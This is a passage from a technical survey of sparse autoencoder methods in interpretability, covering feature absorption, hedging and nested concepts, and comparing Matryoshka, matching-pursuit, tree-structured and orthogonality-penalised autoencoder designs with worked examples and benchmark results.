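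Richer data can rule out the second recipe. If "animal" varies in strength while m stays fixed, no single vector describes every dog. An occasional input with m alone also rules out the recipe. Chanin and colleagues tried both changes and still found partial or complete absorption. Unlike the merged latents, separate latents for a and m would have reconstructed these inputs exactly. So whether a merged latent is a mistake in a real model depends partly on how much the model's activations vary in these ways.

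### Whole concept vectors

The case for a + m starts from what a concept vector should do. In the theory of Park and colleagues, adding the vector for "mammal" should make mammal words more likely and leave the odds among all other words alone. Their theorem puts "dog" at a + m, "trout" at a − m and "brick" at zero, so the two candidate vectors change the words' scores as follows:

| Vector added | dog | trout | brick |
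|---|---|---|---|
| a + m | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| m | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Only a + m singles out mammals. The vector m represents a narrower contrast between mammals and other animals, so it also makes "trout" less likely than "brick". To make a model mention a mammal in a passage about bricks, a researcher would want a + m, which the absorbed latent supplies. Park and colleagues don't defend merged latents, however.

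An autoencoder can only reconstruct an activation by adding vectors, but the whole concept vectors do not add up to the activation. On a dog, they sum to 2a + m.

A defender can reply that concept vectors are directions for reading or changing an activation and need not be its components. This is consistent with the theory, which describes the effect of adding a vector and does not require an activation to be the sum of every concept that applies. An autoencoder, however, reconstructs an activation by adding its latents' contributions. If its "mammal" latent supplies all of a + m, its "animal" latent has to stay off on dogs, so it again fails to fire on some animals.

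### No single correct dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, question whether there is one right set of latents. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where "atomic" means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

To test completeness, the researchers trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some insertions improved the reconstruction because they added information the smaller autoencoder lacked. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", and the autoencoder with 768 had nothing similar. Other insertions made the reconstruction worse because the smaller autoencoder already represented the same information, which was then counted twice. The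 researchers sorted latents into these two groups by whether their decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any decoder direction in the smaller autoencoder.

A merged "mammal" latent would belong to the second group. Adding it to an autoencoder that already has latents for a and m would change the reconstruction of a dog to 2a + 2m. Its cosine with each is 0.71, so it would just pass the threshold for both. Leask and colleagues found latents that resembled several latents of a smaller autoencoder at once, and suggest that they are compositions. They illustrate this with coloured shapes. An autoencoder with six latents, for three colours and three shapes, needs two active latents per object, while one with nine latents for the combinations needs only one.

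To test whether latents are atomic, they trained a meta-SAE on the decoder directions of an autoencoder with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE, a second autoencoder like the one that broke down the "Einstein" latent, had 2,304 units and used about four for each direction. A latent for rugby broke down into parts that included sport, words starting with R, and references to Ireland. When GPT-4o-mini had to match a description of the parts to one of five latents, it chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts closely resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder similar in size to the meta-SAE.

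These breakdowns show that specific latents contain general parts, which may seem to support the additive view, but nothing shows that those parts are final. The meta-SAE had only one unit for every 21 decoder directions, so it had to share units among latents, and a meta-SAE of a different size might well have shared them differently. Its units explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the parts it found in a latent for the Android operating system included "Californian cities".

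Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing an autoencoder's size to suit the task. By that standard, neither a + m nor m is a mistake in itself. Someone sorting texts by subject may prefer a latent for the whole concept, a + m, while someone studying how a model tells mammals from fish may prefer the difference, m.

Continuous concepts strengthen the case against a single correct dictionary. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B arranges weekdays, colours and temperatures along curves and surfaces. An autoencoder can represent a circle with a few latents that span its plane, or with many latents that each cover a short arc. Real autoencoders mixed the two. Bhalla and colleagues argue that if two training runs divide the same circle at different points, the results may be equally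 valid.

Even if researchers are free to choose a level of detail, the hole in the "animal" latent is still a flaw. "Animal" is a sensible unit, and so is the set of "mammal", "bird" and "fish", but "animal" minus whichever kinds have their own latents is not. Changing the autoencoder's size does not reliably fix this, because narrow autoencoders tend towards hedging and wide ones towards absorption. Researchers can still detect every animal by adding up how much of a all the active latents supply, so the hole arguably matters only for tasks that rely on a single latent. This remedy depends on a being a real component of the activation, as the additive view claims.

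### What the model's circuits read

A dictionary can reconstruct every activation and still describe the model badly. Later layers of a model don't use latents. They contain circuits, groups of weights that together carry out one computation, and each circuit reads the activation along directions of its own. Interpretability researchers have debated a thought experiment about this, which separates three assumptions that people often treat as one:

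1. A feature's value on any input is a single number.
2. A circuit can read this value, at least approximately, by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction.
3. The activation is the sum of all the features' directions, each multiplied by its value.

In the thought experiment, the first two assumptions hold and the third fails. A model represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions. Each animal has its own direction, and only a few are present at a time. Fifty attributes, such as furriness, size and tail length, have directions that span the same space, so the vector for "elephant" is also a particular combination of attributes.

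Some circuits read the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read attribute directions. One might read furriness to predict that an animal in the room will cause problems for people with allergies, and another might read the same size direction for elephants, houses and economies. Since circuits use both, animals and attributes are both features of the model.

On an input about an elephant, the activation equals both the elephant vector and the sum of the attribute vectors at an elephant's values. Adding the two descriptions gives twice the activation, which is double counting, as in 2a + m. Halving all the values fixes the sum, but the values then no longer match what the circuits read, and a circuit about elephants appears to take half its input from "elephant" and half from fifty attributes. Using only one of the two sets doesn't help either, because a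 circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections in a dictionary of animals, and a circuit about elephants has fifty in a dictionary of attributes.

Critics of the example argue that the attributes are the real units. If the attributes fix the whole vector, the model cannot distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with identical attributes, so "elephant" is only a common combination of attributes, as "red triangle" is of "red" and "triangle". The reply is that the model has circuits for some combinations and not others, and a list of attributes does not show those circuits any more than a list of neurons would. The example can also be changed to meet the criticism, by giving the animals fifty dimensions for attributes and another fifty for an arbitrary label that identifies each animal. Circuits that read attributes and circuits that read whole animals would still require different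 dictionaries.

Another criticism is that further training could leave a model without a single "elephant" vector. Suppose the model later learns how many points each animal's name is worth in Scrabble, and stores this as a new attribute. New circuits about elephants might read a vector that includes the Scrabble attribute, while old circuits would read one without it. But the same problem can arise whatever the model's geometry, because a direction can shift during further training while older circuits keep reading the old one. An accurate tool should then report two related directions.

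A sparse autoencoder with 1,050 latents would probably not learn all the animals and attributes, even though sparsity often makes it possible to recover more directions than there are dimensions. The attributes are not sparse. Nearly every animal has some value for size and furriness, so a sparsity penalty discourages using latents for them.

The example shows that the third assumption can fail, but not that it fails in language models. The example applies naturally to nested concepts, because one circuit could read a, another m and a third a + m. The ablations on "short" give some evidence about what a real model reads, since the spelling computation depended on the shared S component and not on the rest of the vector.

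The thought experiment's remedy is to break the model's weights into circuits first, then look at which directions each circuit reads. This is a much larger task than training an autoencoder, and the results for the same activation may differ between circuits.

### A theory that can fail

Peng and colleagues turn the additive view into a testable theory. They assume that activations are sums of a fixed set of atomic features, with at most K present at once. Under their uniqueness theorem, no other dictionary describes the activations as economically as these features do, provided that every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. A dictionary with fewer directions would need at least 2K active directions on some input.

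But the additive parts do not always give the most economical description. In the working example, a and a + m describe each animal with one vector, while a and m need two for a dog. If the theorem is applied to those data, which the paper does not do, the atoms are a and a + m. If each input in the thought experiment contains one animal, the atoms are the thousand animals, not the fifty attributes, even though circuits use both.

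If the strengths of a and m vary separately, the shorter description is no longer available. The theorem still does not show that a and m are the atoms, because no input contains "mammal" without "animal". Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for nested families, which concerns when the latents fire and only partly determines the child's direction.

The theory predicts that many latents in a small autoencoder should reappear in every larger one, that autoencoders trained on different texts should share latents, and that large enough autoencoders should have separate latents for parent and child concepts. To test these predictions, the researchers trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector.

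About 70% of the decoder directions in autoencoders with 4,096 latents had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, the figure was at most 15%. This much agreement would be unlikely if the choice of units were arbitrary.

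These matches are weak evidence about absorption, though. The decoder direction of an absorbed "animal" latent is still a, so it would match an intended "animal" latent perfectly. The researchers also compared latents by the correlation of their activations, again with a threshold of 0.7, but the absorbed latent would pass that test too. In the working example, it fires on 20% of inputs and the intended latent fires on 25%, and their correlation is 0.87.

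The prediction about parents and children is more informative. The researchers looked at the prefix "a" and its two-letter children, such as "ab" and "ap", in autoencoders of different sizes for one of the embedding models. The table gives the share of cases on which the "a" latent fired:

| Number of latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
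| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 2,048 latents, "ab", "ap" and "as" each had their own latent, which included part of the "a" direction. "ah" had no latent of its own. The "a" latent still fired on every case of "ah" and contained a little of the "ah" direction, as hedging would predict. In the largest autoencoder, all four children had separate latents, and the "a" latent again fired on nearly all cases of "a".

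The limit on active latents also rose with autoencoder size, from 32 per text in the small ones to 128 in the two largest. When the researchers gave the smaller autoencoders the higher limit, the dip in the middle disappeared. A low limit therefore seems to have caused the merging, and more latents alone might not have undone it. This supports the view that the sparsity limit produced the merged latents and that they were not units of the model. However, the evidence comes from spelling in embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing activations inside language models next.

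### Observations that would favour one view

To help choose between a merged latent a + m and separate parts, researchers could measure the strengths of a and m in passages where mammals range from a passing mention to the main subject. If the ratio of the two strengths varies, no single direction fits all the passages, and the additive view describes them better. If the ratio is fixed, the merged latent describes them just as well with fewer active units.

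Researchers would have to edit activations to find out which direction the model uses, because natural inputs may not distinguish the possibilities. For example, two neurons in the next layer could both detect mammals, one by computing the dot product of the activation with m, and the other by computing the dot product with a + m and subtracting 1. Both replace negative results with zero.

| Activation | Neuron that reads m | Neuron that reads a + m |
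|---|---|---|
| dog (a + m) | 1 | 1 |
| trout (a) | 0 | 0 |
| brick (0) | 0 | 0 |
| edited: m alone | 1 | 0 |
| edited: 2a | 0 | 1 |

The neurons respond alike to every natural input but differently to both edits. Training on nested concepts gives a model little reason to prefer one to the other, since every mammal in the data is also an animal. A real model might contain both. The additive parts are favoured if the computations that depend on "mammal" generally respond to m alone, and whole concept vectors are favoured if they also need a. If the model has a mixture, no single dictionary matches everything its computations use, as in the example of the thousand animals. Such edits need care, because an activation unlike any in training can also disturb unrelated parts of the model.

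To test the claim that no correct dictionary exists, researchers could train several autoencoders on a language model's activations, varying the size, texts and random starting point, and gradually loosen the limit on active latents. If the "animal" latents come to fire on all animals and the "mammal" latents on all mammals at every size, the choice of size matters less than Leask and colleagues suggest. The decoder directions would not have to match exactly, since the theory of Peng and colleagues allows the child concept's direction to vary. If the inputs that activate the latents keep changing with size, however loose the limit, there is more reason to choose a dictionary to suit its purpose.

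## Autoencoders built for nested concepts

In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, renumbering the latents leaves the loss unchanged, and any latent may fire with or without any other. Nothing in the design keeps an "animal" latent firing on dogs when a single latent that combines "dog" and "animal" can give the same reconstruction with fewer active latents. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 change this by ranking the latents, choosing them one at a time, arranging them in a tree or keeping their directions apart.

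### Nested reconstructions

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the early ones to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls, because each smaller autoencoder sits inside a larger one. On Gemma-2-2B they used 65,536 latents in five levels, with boundaries after latents 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. One training step works like this:

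1. The encoder computes all the latents at once, and the BatchTopK rule keeps the largest values.
2. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the first 2,048 latents alone.
3. It adds the latents up to number 6,144 for a second reconstruction, and so on until the fifth reconstruction uses every latent.
4. The loss adds up the squared errors of all five reconstructions.

In the working example, suppose the "animal" latent comes before the boundary and the "mammal" latent after it. Under full absorption, the "animal" latent stays off for a dog, so the inner reconstruction is zero and its squared error against a + m is 2. With the intended latents, the inner reconstruction omits only m, and the squared error is 1. If the penalty is λ per active latent, absorption reduces the penalty by λ for every dog but adds 1 to the error, so it raises the total loss when λ is below 1. In an ordinary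 autoencoder, absorption lowers the total loss for any λ above zero.

This protection requires a boundary between the two latents. If "animal" and "mammal" are both among the first 2,048, every reconstruction includes both, and training rewards absorption as much as before. More boundaries should therefore reduce absorption. Bussmann and colleagues measured more absorption with three levels than with five, and slightly less with ten than with five, although ten levels made the latents harder to interpret and the reconstructions less useful to the model.

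The first test of the Matryoshka autoencoder used artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. In an ordinary autoencoder, the latent for a parent feature stopped firing whenever one of the parent's children was present. In the Matryoshka autoencoder, it kept firing, and the decoder directions matched the true ones with only small overlaps.

They also trained ordinary autoencoders of several sizes on a small language model for children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and its latent for female names still fired on both. This example is closer to "mammal" and "animal" than the spelling example is, because being a female name is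 part of what "Lily" means in these stories.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 40 latents active on average, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05 for first letters, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK autoencoder needed three. But its reconstructions were slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and it took about 50% longer to train. When Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into the language model, its predictions worsened about equally with both types of autoencoder at higher L0.

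### Hedging in the inner levels

An inner level is a narrow autoencoder, and narrow autoencoders hedge the most. The innermost level on Gemma has only 2,048 latents.

The working example shows how strong this effect can be. A lone latent does best at 0.97a + 0.23m. In a Matryoshka autoencoder the first latent also takes part in the full reconstruction, where its m component does harm, because it adds some m to every trout and the second latent can't take a negative value to remove it. The best compromise, leaving out the constants, is about 0.99a + 0.12m for the first latent and −0.12a + 0.99m for the second:

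| Solution | First latent | Average error, first latent alone | Average error, both latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full absorption | a, off on dogs | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Intended latents | a | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Slight hedging | 0.99a + 0.12m | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The intended latents score better than latents with absorption, but slightly hedged latents score better still. The penalty doesn't remove this advantage, because the intended and hedged latents fire on the same inputs.

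Giving the inner error less weight reduces hedging but also weakens the protection against absorption. Halving the weight cuts the m component of the first latent from 0.12 to 0.08, but absorption then lowers the loss once λ exceeds 0.5 instead of 1. Bussmann and colleagues tried something similar on Gemma, weighting each level's error by the number of latents it adds. Gemma's predictions from the reconstructions became about as good as with an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder, but absorption got worse. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, mention a later refinement of the Matryoshka design that aims to reduce the merging of correlated features in small autoencoders.

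*From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that, on artificial data in which sibling features were at right angles, Matryoshka autoencoders gave siblings decoder directions with negative cosines. Hedging could explain this. Suppose the "animal" latent contains a little of m and a little of b, the direction that "bird" adds. The "mammal" latent then has to cancel the b on a dog, and the "bird" latent has to cancel the m on a bird, so the two latents' directions end up pointing partly away from each other. In a real model a negative cosine need not be an error, since Shang and colleagues found negative cosines between siblings without using an autoencoder.

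### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder decides in a single pass whether each latent fires. *From Flat to Hierarchical* replaces this encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing that chooses latents in sequence:

1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Take the dot product of the remainder with every decoder direction, and choose the latent with the largest.
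3. Subtract that latent's contribution from the remainder.
4. Repeat until the remainder is small or the number of steps reaches a limit.

The aim is to find conditionally orthogonal directions, meaning that directions at different levels of a hierarchy are at right angles, as a and m are, but directions within a level may overlap. After each step, the remainder is at right angles to the latent the algorithm just subtracted. With a dictionary of a and m, the algorithm therefore cleanly separates the representation of a dog into its two components.

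This property concerns the remainder, however, and not the dictionary. Suppose the dictionary also contains a merged latent along (a + m)/√2. These are the dot products at the first step:

| Latent | dog (a + m) | trout (a) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 |
| m | 1 | 0 |
| (a + m)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

On a dog, the algorithm chooses the merged latent, which accounts for the whole input, so the "animal" latent does not fire, just as under absorption. The algorithm would choose the "animal" latent first only if "animal" were at least 2.4 times as strong as "mammal" on that input. The encoder alone therefore doesn't prevent merging, which depends on whether training puts a merged latent in the dictionary.

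With a limit of one step, training would favour the merged latent, because a and m need two steps to reconstruct a dog. With more steps, both dictionaries reconstruct the working example exactly, so reconstruction error does not favour either. If the strengths of "animal" and "mammal" vary separately, the merged latent leaves a residual on most dogs, while a and m still reconstruct them in two steps.

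The toy test in *From Flat to Hierarchical* was of this last kind. It had 11 parent features, three of which had three children each, and the strength of every active feature varied around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Matching pursuit recovered the directions and strengths exactly when siblings were at right angles or had a cosine similarity of 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered them only partly. At 0.9 it still separated parents from children but no longer captured the similarity between siblings. Ordinary autoencoders showed absorption throughout, and Matryoshka autoencoders avoided it only in some runs.

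The autoencoders in this comparison differed in more than their encoders. The others had to average 1.36 active latents, the true number, whereas matching pursuit had no target and ran until almost none of the input was left to reconstruct. Absorption reduces the number of active latents, so removing the target removes much of the pressure toward it. Matching pursuit also used the same vectors for encoding and decoding, which was enough to prevent absorption in earlier toy models with an ordinary encoder. The Matryoshka autoencoders may also have had too little training, since they ran for 15,000 steps, compared with 40,000 in the toy experiment by Bussmann and colleagues.

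On four vision models, matching pursuit reconstructed activations better than other autoencoders with the same number of active latents. Its dictionaries contained more overlapping directions than the other autoencoders' did, but the latents it chose for any one input overlapped less. *From Flat to Hierarchical* found the same pattern in a small language model trained on children's stories. This pattern doesn't rule out merging, because a dictionary could contain a, m and (a + m)/√2 but never use the merged latent together with a or m.

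Cao and colleagues measured absorption directly on layer 5 of GPT-2 small and found that matching pursuit did significantly worse than an ordinary TopK autoencoder. Matching pursuit is also slower, because it compares the remainder with the whole dictionary at every step. *From Flat to Hierarchical* does not present it as a superior design, and acknowledges that a greedy choice at each step may not produce the best combination.

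### Small autoencoders inside a parent

An autoencoder with its latents arranged in a tree can be built so that a "mammal" latent never fires while its parent is off. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) bases its design on the geometry of Park and colleagues, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what is specific to corgis.

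Their autoencoder has a top level that works like an ordinary TopK autoencoder and keeps the 32 strongest latents. Each top-level latent has a small autoencoder of its own, which runs only when that latent fires. It projects the activation down to four or eight dimensions, chooses at most one of 16 or 64 child latents, and projects the result back up. The reconstruction is

x_hat = sum over active parents j of (z_j d_j + what the chosen child of j adds)

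where z_j is the parent's value and d_j its decoder direction. For a dog in the working example, the parent supplies a and the child supplies m. A second term in the loss, with a weight of 0.1, measures how well the top level does without the children, so that parents do more than switch their children on.

Absorption within a family has almost no benefit here, because only parents count towards the limit of 32 and a "mammal" child takes up no extra place. But the gate does not stop the top level from learning a separate latent along a + m. For a dog, that latent would take up one place, just as the "animal" latent does, but it would reduce the top-level error by 1 because the "animal" latent alone misses m. With the weight of 0.1, the loss would fall by 0.1 per dog. As in a Matryoshka autoencoder, the general latent is safe from absorption only if the specific one stays out of the top level,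 and the main reason to expect that is a shortage of top-level latents.

Muchane and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, run on Wikipedia articles in many languages. These autoencoders reconstructed activations much better than an ordinary TopK autoencoder of the same top-level size, although part of the gain may come from having more active latents, since 32 parents with one child each can supply 64 directions. They also showed less first-letter absorption, and it grew more slowly with width.

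They also translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16 appeared in only one of the two sets for the new design, against 9.8 for the ordinary autoencoder, so the new design reused somewhat more latents across languages. It adds little computation because most of its small autoencoders are inactive on any given input.

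The two levels and the number of children per parent are fixed in advance, but training determines what the latents represent, and some of the resulting parent-child pairs are not nested concepts. A latent for marriage had children for engagement and divorce, and a latent for the San Francisco Bay Area had one for Stanford. These children represent different subjects within a topic. Divorce, for example, is not a kind of marriage. The gate ensures that the parent's latent fires whenever the child's does, but not that the child's concept implies the parent's.

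### Parents as sums of their children

Luo and colleagues instead learn the links between parent and child latents during training. They train four JumpReLU autoencoders together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, and each must reconstruct the activation on its own. The number and sizes of these levels are fixed in advance. Every 5,000 training steps, they match each latent to the latent in the next smaller autoencoder with the most similar encoder direction, which becomes its parent. The 20% with the weakest matches get no parent.

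An additional term in the loss compares the parent's contribution with the total contribution of its children:

‖parent's contribution − sum of the children's contributions‖²

Training also replaces some parents by the sum of their children when it computes the reconstruction, with a stated rate of 5%. (The printed formula would replace 95% of them, presumably by mistake.)

In the working example, suppose the larger autoencoder has one latent for mammals, along a + m, and one for other animals, along a. Their contributions sum to a on a trout and a + m on a dog. The "animal" latent in the smaller autoencoder has to match both sums with a single direction, as a lone latent would, so its best direction is again 0.97a + 0.23m. The term therefore favours hedging in the parent latent.

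It is also unaffected by absorption among the children, because intended latents along a and m in the larger autoencoder would give the same sums. Each level reconstructs the activation separately, so a merged "mammal" latent in one autoencoder and an "animal" latent in another don't count a twice. Luo and colleagues don't try to remove splitting, which they treat as evidence of a hierarchy to extract.

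Absorption nevertheless fell, but only at larger sizes. On layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 50 active latents, the largest of the four autoencoders scored 0.922 on a version of the absorption test in which higher is better, against 0.844 for an ordinary autoencoder of the same size. The smallest scored 0.983 against 0.988. The largest pair reconstructed almost the same share of the variance, 71.0% and 71.2%. Luo and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy may reduce absorption in general, as in the Matryoshka design, but the calculation above gives no reason to expect the parent-child term to reduce it.

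A child can also fire without its parent, because the parent does not gate the child. Luo and colleagues measured this mismatch by predicting that a parent would fire whenever any of its children did, then counting the errors. The average distance by this measure was 21.3, and it rose to 29.7 without the term linking parents and children. Parents and children also fired together more often than pairs matched after separate training, and a language model judged more of them to be genuine hierarchies.

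### A tree that changes during training

The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues combines a gate with nested reconstruction. It has two or four layers of latents, and each latent may have a parent in any earlier layer. The gate sets a latent to zero when its parent is off. The loss adds the reconstruction error of the first layer alone, the error of the first two layers together, and so on, as in a Matryoshka autoencoder.

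A fixed tree would leave many children under parents that rarely fire, where they would get little training. The Tree SAE therefore moves children that have not fired for 10 million tokens. For each possible parent, it adds up the training error on the inputs where that parent fires. It then distributes the children so that the smallest total per child is as large as possible. If two parents have totals of 6 and 3 and there are three children to distribute, the first parent gets two and the second gets one, which gives 3 per child under both parents.

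This procedure places children where there is error left to reduce, regardless of meaning. A dead latent assigned to a "time" parent may learn a kind of time, or it may learn something unrelated that also reduces the error. In the second case, training can reduce the error by keeping the parent's value slightly above zero on inputs unrelated to time, so that the gate lets the child fire. That could explain why the "time" latent in the earlier example fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat".

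Cao and colleagues compared autoencoders with about 24,000 latents on GPT-2 small. The Tree SAE and the Matryoshka autoencoder had similar amounts of absorption and splitting, and both had less than an ordinary TopK autoencoder. The Tree SAE reconstructed activations better than either of the others. With 6,000 latents, it also had less absorption than a Matryoshka autoencoder of the same size, but with 49,000 the two had about the same amount.

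To check whether the links between parents and children made sense, Cao and colleagues trained a probe for each child and tested whether the decoder directions of parent and child were both among the five closest to it. The Tree SAE passed much more often than the other designs, but the test favours it because its loss was designed to bring both directions close to the child's concept. The test could even favour a faulty parent direction, since a probe along m would fail the correct parent a but overlap with a hedged parent along 0.97a + 0.23m.

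The drawbacks are that many latents never fire and some links still connect unrelated concepts. Cao and colleagues suggest a softer gate as a remedy for the dead latents.

Trees that allow only one parent per child are also limited when categories overlap. A dog is both a mammal and a pet, but a latent for dogs can have only one of these as its parent. The tree must either include a second dog latent under the other parent or leave dogs out of that category. When Bussmann and colleagues traced how latents in small autoencoders related to latents in larger ones, they often found several possible parents for a latent and kept only the strongest link to make a readable tree.

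### Penalising overlap

OrtSAE, a 2025 design, leaves the latents unranked and penalises similar decoder directions. Under full absorption, the decoder directions of "animal" and "mammal" have a cosine of 0.71, while the intended directions, a and m, have a cosine of zero. The penalty therefore favours the intended latents.

Suppose the penalty is γ times the squared cosine, and each active latent adds λ to the loss. In the working example, absorption removes 0.05λ from the loss on average and adds 0.5γ, so it raises the loss overall once γ exceeds 0.1λ. If mammals made up only 0.1% of inputs, that threshold would fall to 0.002λ. A penalty on the decoder does not depend on how often a latent fires, so it has the greatest influence on rare concepts.

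That is a problem if the model's own vectors overlap. In the opening example, the model adds (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy", which have a cosine of 0.6. A strong penalty would push the decoder directions towards a right angle, for instance (1, 0) and (0, 1). Reconstructing a happy text would then require the "cat" latent to activate at 0.6, even if the text mentioned no cat. Prieto and colleagues found overlapping directions in small networks for concepts that often occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", so the problem may also occur outside this made-up example. A penalty on squared cosines would also discourage the negative cosines between siblings that Shang and colleagues measured.

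Penalizing overlap between latents can help or hurt with nested concepts, depending on how the model represents them. Suppose an autoencoder has split "animal" into three latents along a + m, a + b and a + f, where a is shared by all animals and m, b and f are specific to mammals, birds and fish. Removing the overlap requires a fourth latent for a, which leaves the other three with only m, b and f. This is an improvement if the model represents "mammal" as the sum of two separate features, a and m. If the model instead treats "mammal" as a single feature along a + m, the penalty replaces the correct direction with only part of it.

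A penalty on overlap can't always identify the parts either. Like tied weights, it allows the pair (a + m)/√2 and (a − m)/√2, because these are at right angles.

Muchane and colleagues instead penalise the dot product between one top-level latent's encoder direction and another's decoder direction. This allows real overlap, since the best detector for "cat" is at right angles to the vector for "happy". But it also allows absorption. Each absorbed latent's encoder direction is at right angles to the other's decoder direction, so the penalty is zero, as it is for the intended latents. Muchane and colleagues introduced the penalty to discourage duplicate latents and found that it mainly prevented dead ones.

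### Absorption scores and the right concepts

A low absorption score shows that general latents keep firing, but not that the autoencoder has found the right directions or has latents for the specific concepts at all. The table gives the SAEBench score for four solutions to the working example, with a probe along a. The last column gives the average cosine between the latents and the true directions, with each latent matched to a different direction, a or m.

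| Solution | Absorption score on a dog | Average cosine with the true directions |
|---|---|---|
| Intended latents | 0 | 1 |
| Full absorption | 1 | 0.85 |
| Slight hedging, as in the Matryoshka example | 0 | 0.99 |
| A single latent along a | 0 | 1, but "mammal" has no latent |

The hedged latents get a perfect absorption score because the "animal" latent supplies slightly more of *a* than the dog contains, and the "mammal" latent subtracts the excess. The single latent also gets a perfect score, because there is no specific latent to absorb anything. An autoencoder without a latent for "short" would do well on the first-letter test for the same reason. The latents for "Lily" and "Sue" show that a Matryoshka autoencoder can keep both levels, but they are selected examples from one small model.

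Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate their data, so they can check learned directions against the true ones. Their benchmark contains 128 trees, in which each feature down to the third level has four children. At most one of a parent's children is present at a time, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. This link between strengths encourages merging, because a merged latent can follow both if their ratio stays nearly fixed.

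The experiment compared five types of autoencoder, trained at average L0 values from 15 to 45 with five runs per setting. The true average number of active features was 34. The decoder directions of Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true directions best, and their latents were the best detectors of the true features, although their reconstructions were poor. Their lead shrank at low L0, apparently because many of their latents never fired. The result suggests that the benefit of nested reconstruction outweighs the hedging it causes, at least in data of this kind.

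Matching pursuit showed the opposite pattern, with good reconstruction but poor recovery of the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to superposition. The benchmark has far more features than dimensions, so every activation overlaps slightly with thousands of unrelated directions. An encoder that keeps searching the unexplained remainder of an activation can use these chance overlaps to reduce the error without learning any feature. The toy tree in *From Flat to Hierarchical* had 20 features in 20 dimensions, so there was little or no such overlap to use, which may explain why matching pursuit did so well there. Cao and colleagues found a similar split on GPT-2 small, where matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but less interpretable latents than the other designs.

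The benchmark is built on the additive view, in which a child's true direction is what it adds to its parent, m in the working example. It therefore counts a latent along a + m as partly wrong, even though Park and colleagues would call that the concept vector for "mammal". A high score shows that an autoencoder finds additive parts when the data consist of them, but not whether a language model's activations do.

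Researchers can also test autoencoders on models trained on board games, because they know which facts about the board the model should represent. On a chess model, Bussmann and colleagues found no clear difference between Matryoshka autoencoders and other types at low L0, and somewhat worse results for Matryoshka at high L0. They point out that the model has only 512 dimensions, so 150 active latents are a large share of its capacity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five types of autoencoder, but none was tree-shaped or penalised overlapping directions, so the evidence for those designs comes from first-letter tests, probes and labelled examples.
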